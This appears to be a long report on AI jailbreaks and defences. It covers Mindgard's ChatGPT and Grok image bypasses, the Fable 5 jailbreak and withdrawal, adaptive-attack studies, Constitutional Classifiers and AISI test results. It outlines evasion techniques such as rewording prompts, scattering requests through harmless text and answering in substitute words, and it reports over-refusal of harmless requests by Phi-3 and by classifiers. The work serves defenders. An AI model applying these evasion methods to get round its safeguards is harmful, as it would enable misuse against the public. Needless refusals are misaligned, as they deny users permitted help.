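Microsoft's bounty requires coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Microsoft usually pays nothing for flaws that are already public. Some researchers and journalists prefer to publish early if a company is slow to respond.

The main argument for waiting is that a jailbreak is often just text, which anyone can copy. The 4chan competitions show how quickly a group can use a wording that works. The method may also work on other companies' assistants, or on later models, as the old DeepSeek jailbreak did.

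Warning people about a jailbreak also protects them less than warning them about a leak. Someone who learns that Copilot can leak email can disconnect the mailbox until Microsoft fixes the problem. A woman whose face might appear in a deepfake has no similar precaution, and people who want to make the deepfake learn how from the warning.

But a private report doesn't always lead to a fix. Jones spent three months raising his concerns, and Microsoft began blocking some of his prompts within two days of his public letters. It also changed Designer after 404 Media reported on the deepfakes. Keeping a method secret helps only if attackers don't already know it, and in the Designer case they knew it first. Even when a company accepts a report, the fix can take a long time. The one for CoSnitch took eight months. A jailbreak may never be completely fixed, so a researcher who promised to wait for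 a complete fix might never publish.

Anthropic notes that security experts have long considered it beneficial to find software flaws and disclose them responsibly, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. It adds that the US government takes the same view "in the vast majority of cases". The argument is weaker for publishing an unfixed jailbreak. Responsible disclosure usually means warning the company first, and defenders gain from software flaw reports largely because they can install a fix, which users can't do for the model behind Copilot.

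The Microsoft cases suggest that much of the pressure on the company comes from proof that a failure exists, which researchers can provide without publishing a working prompt. A researcher can tell the company everything, set a deadline, and then publicly report the product affected, the type of harm and the success rate while withholding the exact method, as Kumar and Maple did with GitHub Copilot. This gives the company a reason to act while revealing less to attackers. But outsiders can't check the claim or test the repair unless the researcher also gives the method to someone independent, such as a government institute.

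## Why does fixing one exploit leave others open?

Once a company accepts a report, it can block the reported prompt, block a whole class of similar prompts, or remove the weakness that made the prompt work. Blocking a prompt can take only days, as when Microsoft blocked some of the phrases Shane Jones had reported in Copilot Designer. Removing the weakness gives the best protection, but when the weakness is in a language model, the developers may not know how to remove it.

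### Three kinds of repair

Microsoft completely removed a weakness in the video application described earlier, in which an outdated copy of FFmpeg let an attacker make the company's server send requests. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the developers installed a secure version and moved the program into an isolated environment that couldn't reach the network. They didn't have to list every malicious video file an attacker might upload, because the new version closed the known flaw and the isolation limits the damage from any similar flaw found later.

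Copilot has also had a flaw of this conventional kind. Researchers found that someone who intercepted encrypted answers from GPT-4 or Copilot could reconstruct the text from the lengths of the tokens. Filtering prompts would have been useless because the eavesdropper didn't send any. The only remedy was to transmit the answers more securely.

Harmful answers are harder to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces one, testers may not know how often that prompt or a similar one would work, why it worked, or what other approaches would have the same effect. Developers who don't know why a prompt worked can't be confident of removing the cause, so they usually block the prompts they know about, or train the model or a classifier to recognise similar ones.

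Blocking one prompt doesn't block its variants. If ten words in a prompt each have two possible substitutes, the prompt has 3¹⁰ (59,049) versions, even if the attacker keeps the same word order, language and pretext. Many of those versions won't work, but the attacker needs only one that does.

Blocking a whole class of prompts can stop versions that nobody has written yet. But developers have to work out the limits of the class from the examples they have, and attackers can look for prompts just outside those limits. If developers widen the class to catch these, they also catch more harmless requests, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same thing.

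Developers could in principle remove the weakness through unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous material. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists unlearning among the areas where later research has repeatedly broken published defences.

### Violent images from ChatGPT

In early May 2026, the British security company Mindgard examined a prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing because it produced uncanny pictures. Its *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that changing a word or two led ChatGPT to make graphic images of violence and sexual abuse. The prompt was open-ended and didn't ask for violent or sexual content, so a filter that looked for such requests would have found little to block.

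The BBC reported the finding in June. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), which summarises the BBC's story, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against such requests, but the researchers said small changes to the prompt still got past them. After a follow-up test, Mindgard concluded that OpenAI had probably added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's tendency to produce such images.

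Mindgard was guessing about a system it couldn't see inside, but its guess fits the result. If a minor rewording gets around a repair, the repair probably covers one prompt or a narrow class. Such a repair still helps, since many people copy viral prompts unchanged. Mindgard gave no success rates from before and after the repair, so outsiders can't tell whether the images became rare or only slightly harder to get. The company also sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to stress that the problem remains.

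OpenAI was also working on a fix closer to the cause, according to Analytics Insight. If a request depended on an image the user hadn't attached, ChatGPT would ask for it instead of inventing one. This could block many wordings of the exploit at once, and it should cause ordinary users little trouble, since they would probably want to know they had forgotten the image. It would not change what the model can draw, so another kind of prompt might still produce similar images.

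Mindgard had already found one other way around ChatGPT's image safeguards that year. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a method of making sexualised images of fictitious and real people. The company discovered it on January 1, told OpenAI on January 28 and published its finding on February 19.

OpenAI's repairs couldn't protect users of other companies' products. On June 11, Mindgard found that the viral prompt also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's assistant. Mindgard reported the problem the next day and received an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) says the method still worked for the researchers in July, though Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard explained that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. A jailbreak that works only some of the time may fail several times in a row, so both results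 can be right.

Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that the difference might come from each model's training data. If he is right, the two companies could block the same prompt in the same way, but each would have to deal with its own training data to remove the underlying tendency.

### Why the US government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn

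The ChatGPT fix seems to have been too narrow. Under pressure from the US government, Anthropic chose a broader fix for Claude Fable 5, but it also caused problems for harmless users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organisations. Because Fable 5 was available to the public, its safeguards had to prevent users from using those abilities in attacks.

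Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details.

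That evening, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which a US official confirmed had come from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

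According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, the country's adversaries could too. Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of treating the jailbreak as an isolated case.

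Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, which may have been a further concern. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding didn't justify a recall. The company says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

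Anthropic also rejected the standard the government seemed to be applying. It suspects that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, it argued, developers would have to stop releasing almost all new frontier models. It aimed instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them hard to find, and to use monitoring to catch attacks that succeeded. For that purpose it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says hurts it with customers.

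The company said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet that standard.

The government was right that a technique found by one group can be found by another, but that doesn't show how much an adversary would gain from it. Anthropic's comparison with other models, described earlier, suggests that Amazon's results added little to what attackers could already do. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, supported Anthropic's view after the company showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that AI models need to answer them. Her point makes the jailbreak seem less alarming, but it also means that blocking it will probably obstruct defenders.

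### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 already obstructed some defenders by design. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because both attackers and defenders do it, while a request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful. The classifiers block both ambiguous and harmful requests. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

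Blocking with a margin makes harmful requests harder to disguise. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and the really harmful ones score 70 or more. If it blocks everything from 70 up, a disguise that lowers the score by 15 points will let through a harmful request that would otherwise score 80. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same disguise fails for every really harmful request, because even one that would otherwise score 70 still scores 55. An attacker would need a disguise that lowers the score by more than 30 points.

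The margin has a clear advantage over blocking known prompts because the developers don't have to foresee the disguise. But the classifier in this example also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 69. The margin may also fail against a disguise that the classifier can't interpret, such as an unfamiliar code, because that could lower the score by much more than 30 points.

In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got into the safety margin but not beyond it. The company still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

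The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports this, and says Anthropic has promised to keep reducing such errors. Without a figure for the increase, outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the extra errors. It's also hard to tell how much security the repair added. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

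The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different technique for producing the same behaviour. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The user may therefore still get much the same help unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 intervene. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, that does little harm, and the main benefit of the fix would be to stop someone from developing the technique into a way of reaching abilities that only Fable 5 has.

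### Learning from one example

Neither case shows how far a repair can extend beyond the attack that prompted it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Rapid Response*. They noted that attackers had broken even some of the best defences within hours of release, so they asked how much a provider could learn from the first few successful attacks, rather than trying to build a defence that would never fail.

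The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak, including Skeleton Key, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a classifier that checked requests. For each kind of attack, they gave the defence as few as one successful example. A language model then used that example to write up to 1,000 similar attacks about other harmful subjects, and the researchers used these to improve the defence.

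They compared five ways of using the generated attacks. The best was to train the input classifier on them, together with harmless requests. With one real example of each kind of attack, this reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. To make a variant, the researchers might translate or misspell words, or write the messages of a Crescendo attack in code.

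When the researchers trained the classifier only on the real examples, about 12% of attacks in the combined tests still succeeded. Adding the largest number of generated attacks to the training data reduced this to about 1.3%.

Another of the five methods was closer to blocking individual prompts. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known attacks, and a filter rejected any request that matched one. Given one example of each kind of attack, this method reduced the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants than the trained classifier did. A provider that has only one example of a jailbreak may therefore do better to train on many generated imitations of it than to look for its wording.

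These results suggest that a repair can stop more than the prompt that someone reported. However, the unseen attacks were variants of the same six kinds, so the study doesn't show that the classifier would stop a seventh kind. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could change a prompt after seeing the new classifier block it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks to get around it.

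The defence had little effect on harmless users in the experiment, but it could affect them more in practice. The test used questions that people had sent to ChatGPT, with inappropriate ones filtered out. The defence had trained on harmless questions from the same collection, which probably helped it recognise the test questions as harmless. The collection may also contain few of the borderline security requests that caused false positives for Fable 5.

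### Finding the first example

A provider can respond quickly to an attack only if it learns about it, for example through bug reports or monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitoring method that Anthropic uses on Fable 5. After each answer, the system asks the model to judge whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and how urgently a person should review it.

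The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic says that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can leave reviewers with a lot to sort through. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag about 780 of them, along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. This is why the priority score matters, and why a provider may take some time to find the one new jailbreak it needs for training.

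Peng and colleagues say their approach suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, or in which each answer does little damage. If a single answer could cause serious harm, blocking later attempts would not prevent it.

### When the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, looked for attacks suited to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the original tests had generally used fixed collections of known attacks or automated methods that weren't adapted to the defence.

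The new attacks used several kinds of automated search, and more than 500 people took part in a separate attack competition. These are the results of the automated attacks on ten of the defences:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's real task in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
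| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the model when it begins to produce harm | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Attacks succeeded far more often than in the older tests, where fixed attacks had worked against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. Circuit breakers, which Crescendo had often defeated in the tests described earlier, failed every time in the newer tests. A defence's first published score was a poor guide to how it would do against attackers who had studied it.

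On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded as a group in every case. A case counted as broken if anyone in the group broke it, so the result doesn't show that any one person could break them all.

The researchers gave the attackers large resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Against the filters, the automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score for whether each attempt was malicious, which someone using Copilot would not normally get. The success rates therefore describe what a determined attacker might achieve under favourable conditions, not how often a typical attempt would work.

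Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary text, and filters strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless messages.

*Rapid Response* and *The Attacker Moves Second* measured success at different points, which is why they seem to disagree about training on known attacks. Peng and colleagues measured it after the defender had learned from the attacker, while Nasr and colleagues let the attacker learn about the defence first. Nasr's team tested 12 defences, but not the rapid-response classifier, so its success against an attacker who adapts to it is unknown. If it behaved like the others, an attacker with enough time would get through, and the provider would then have a new example to train on.

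Together, the two studies partly support the claim that fixing one exploit leaves others open. A well-designed fix can stop many attacks its developers have never seen, especially those similar to a known attack. There is little evidence that it can stop someone who keeps looking for an attack that still works.

### Repeated rounds on Phi-3

Defenders can respond to adapting attackers by repeatedly attacking their own model and fixing the weaknesses they find. Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "break-fix" cycle.

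In each round, the developers gave the models safety training, ran standard tests and passed the most promising versions to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of them. The red team's members played both low-skilled users, who asked directly for harmful content, and more capable ones, who used encodings, public jailbreaks and gradual escalation. The developers then wrote new training examples to address the failures the team reported.

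After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Haider and colleagues say the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of training usually can. The reduction may be smaller for new attacks, though, because the red team's findings had helped shape the training. A separate automated jailbreak test suggests a smaller change. Phi-3 models gave answers with at least some harm in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the older Phi-2. The models also differed in size and general training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cycle's effect.

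Some of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, three of the models compared as follows:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

The stricter Phi-3 model refused more than twice as many safe prompts as the other. But Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and far fewer safe ones, so developers can sometimes improve one result without making the other much worse. The trade-off depends on how well a model distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones and on how cautious its developers want it to be.

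### New languages and versions

A later version of a model can gain abilities that earlier fixes didn't cover. Microsoft had tested the original Phi-3 models only in English. When it released Phi-3.5 in August 2024 with better support for other languages, the red team had to test again. Fluent speakers tried the same harmful requests, well-known jailbreaks and role-play in four languages.

As described earlier, refusals carried over well among these languages. In a larger automated test, however, the smaller Phi-3.5 model refused 88.1% of malicious prompts in German but only 60.0% in Japanese. A response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and a different test found low rates of harmful content in both languages. Even so, a developer who checked refusals only in German would overestimate the refusal rate in Japanese.

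The more serious gap appeared in all four languages. The red team could use role-play over several turns to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech from the larger Phi-3.5 model. Microsoft had included multi-turn attacks in its tests of the original Phi-3, so repeated rounds of testing had not removed this weakness.

A new version may also be easier to attack because it is more capable. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions more closely, which may make them more likely to follow a carefully written malicious instruction. They warn that fixes can also introduce new risks, and suggest that attackers and defenders work together continuously instead of testing a product once.

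Products such as Copilot use several models and replace them often, so a fix trained into one model may be missing from the model that Copilot chooses for the next request. A filter around the whole product can remain when the model changes, but the new model may be able to interpret disguised requests that the old one couldn't. The provider therefore has to repeat old attacks on each new combination of model and filter, and also look for new attacks.

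## How much harder do layered defences make a jailbreak?

Someone who keeps looking will probably get past any one safeguard, so providers try to make a jailbreak not worth the time, the money or the risk of getting caught. How much deterrence is enough depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a crude joke may give up after five minutes, while a criminal gang might spend weeks on a tool it can sell.

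A provider can also reduce what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because its classifiers route those requests to Opus 4.8, the weaker model. A jailbreak therefore gives the attacker only the difference in capability between the two models. An attacker also has no reason to spend more money or effort on a jailbreak than it would take to get the same help elsewhere, such as from an expert or a model without safeguards.

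Layered defences make a jailbreak harder because an attack has to get past every layer. If an attack has a one in ten chance of passing each of two layers, and the chances are independent, it has a one in a hundred chance of passing both. But similar layers tend to miss the same attacks, so the real gain is usually smaller and has to be measured.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In the chemical weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. The rules on permitted content help stop the classifiers from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

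A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover both sets of rules, and answers to them. Software then translates and rewords these examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless material and train an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this material. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can cut it off partway through. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

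To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. No report had more than five answers that were about as detailed as the unprotected model's.

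The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers and can't tell which ones are wrong. If a project has ten steps and the beginner has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. The 60% comes from the best participant, who got six of the ten answers in full detail across several reports. This calculation probably exaggerates the protection, because partial answers can be useful too and a method that works on one step may work on the next.

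The prototype was also too strict to use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with broader rules on permitted content and smaller classifiers. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests using techniques left out of its training, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. But the human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, so their results don't show how well the practical version would have resisted them.

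Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype:

| Protection | Prompts that obtained a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low probably because participants had changed the questions to get past the classifiers, often so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the dangerous details. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, but the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed.

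One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the output classifier. The system continued to send up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so harmful text could reach the user even when the classifier had made the right decision.

### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked Anthropic's earlier design again. This time, testers found four methods that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

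The researchers found two weaknesses. Attackers could get a question past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through harmless material, such as a large program. They could also have the model answer in substitute words, which the output classifier could not interpret because it checked the answer without the request.

The new design therefore checks each answer together with the request, using two stages to reduce computation. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on values that the protected model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a high score leads to a second check rather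 than a refusal.

Testers attacked the earlier design and three stages of its replacement. They counted a weakness as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the usual detail:

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Real requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
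| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

The table gives stronger evidence that the new approach improved on the old one than that the final system is the safest of the three replacements. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three replacements together had eight in roughly 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the project. Cunningham and colleagues also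 report that expert testers outside the bounty programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the second design in the table, which used the most. Compared with the earlier design, the final system uses about 29 times less compute. The researchers also compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their rebuilt version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that fall.

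The project's results also support combining different kinds of safeguard. On about 7,000 earlier exchanges with testers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less computation.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

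Outsiders have also tested companies' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, it could reliably get forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Jailbreaks became harder to find in at least one subject, biological misuse. AISI compared how two systems released six months apart handled requests on the subject. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

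This is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it compares two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't measure progress across the industry. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, called the time needed a "pretty rough metric". Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, added that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders had improved. The seven hours are also the time an expert needed to discover the method, not the time someone else would need to copy it.

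In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a universal jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

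AISI's blog has no headline about another timed jailbreak of this kind from then until late October 2026. AISI did help test Fable 5 before its release that June. Anthropic says that AISI, the US government, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. That would be a real change from AISI's earlier record, but Anthropic is describing tests of its own product.

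Soon after the release, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. As with Amazon's finding, the dispute is partly about how harmful an answer must be to matter.

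OpenAI has also reported progress since AISI's test. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models are expected to score lower. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training, to reduce the risk that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attackers.

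A second test in the system card comes closer to measuring how much effort an attacker needs. The attacker gets *n* attempts and can adapt over several turns, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. Both tests exclude the classifiers that protect the finished product, so they measure only one layer of defence.

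### Why protection is uneven

A model that is hard to jailbreak on one subject may still be easy to jailbreak on others. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies had built extra safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, and a classifier trained to recognise those does not catch requests involving fraud or harassment. AISI adds that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to protect, because a provider can block more requests without blocking useful work. Even within a protected subject, AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

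The difficulty also varies between companies. Davies's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models at the end of 2025, and five hours for others. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which of its products get the best ones. One assistant can therefore be much harder to jailbreak than another, even if their models are equally capable.

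Open models, which anyone can download, are even harder to protect because a little retraining can undo their refusals and users can run them without the provider's classifiers. The provider also has no account to suspend and can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. According to the summary of Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This could be a safeguard that lasts after someone downloads the model, at least for a time. In October 2026, AISI reported that it was effective and selective for open protein models, but that further training might undo it.

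AISI used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents to test whether more capable models are harder to trick. It compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test and found an R² of 0.097, which means that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models tended to do slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the fortyfold gap between the two systems described above. Greater capability can even help the attacker, as the base64 tests showed.

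Open models also limit what strong safeguards on closed models can achieve. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who lacks the resources to jailbreak the best closed model may only have to wait for an open model to match it. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use it to repair software and prepare for the new abilities before attackers can get them from open models.

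### What bans and fast repairs add

Seven hours may deter a casual user, but not someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate whether safeguards deter enough people. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example involves an imaginary company and a novice with less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm.

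The company first has a red team try to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how much time each member spends getting past the safeguards. It then asks how this extra time would change the novice's chances. If *r* is the number of requests answered, *Q* the number a novice would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and *E(r)* the total time spent evading safeguards, the model assumes that

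p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

Here *p* is the chance of success after a given amount of time. The novice gets the same benefit from the same answers but has to wait longer for them. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend. The company calculates this risk with and without its assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

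Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and would normally get two a day, so the project takes 30 days. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and keeps working adds about one working day. Few people willing to spend 30 days on the project would be put off by one more day.

The result changes if the company monitors for jailbreaks and blocks each one within a day, because the novice then needs a new jailbreak for every two answers, or 30 altogether, instead of just one. At seven hours each, that takes 210 hours, or about 26 working days, which nearly doubles the length of the project. If the company also bans the account after every five answers, and a new account takes two days to obtain, the 12 bans add another 24 days.

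This example assumes that the company notices each jailbreak quickly and that the next one is just as hard to find. If a small change to the wording gets around the repair, the attacker has almost no extra work to do. The training on imitations described in *Rapid Response* would help prevent that. Bans also depend on identity checks, because a ban barely slows an attacker who can open a new account in a minute or use stolen keys, as the Storm-2139 network did.

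The imaginary company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. It learns about jailbreaks from its output classifier, the internet and a bounty programme, and buys them on the black market if a novice could afford them. It tests bans separately, because a red team that kept losing accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. The company tells testers when they would have lost an account, and adds to their time however long another team needed to get a new one past the identity checks.

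The company continues these tests after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The attackers' projects were slow enough that the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a correction within a month would have been soon enough. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily and used example values in the simulation, so a real company would need to justify its own deadline and values.

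They call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, many from expert judgement. It treats attempts as independent and assumes that novices ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards. Its most important limit, which *Rapid Response* shares, is that it applies only to harms that take many requests over days or weeks.

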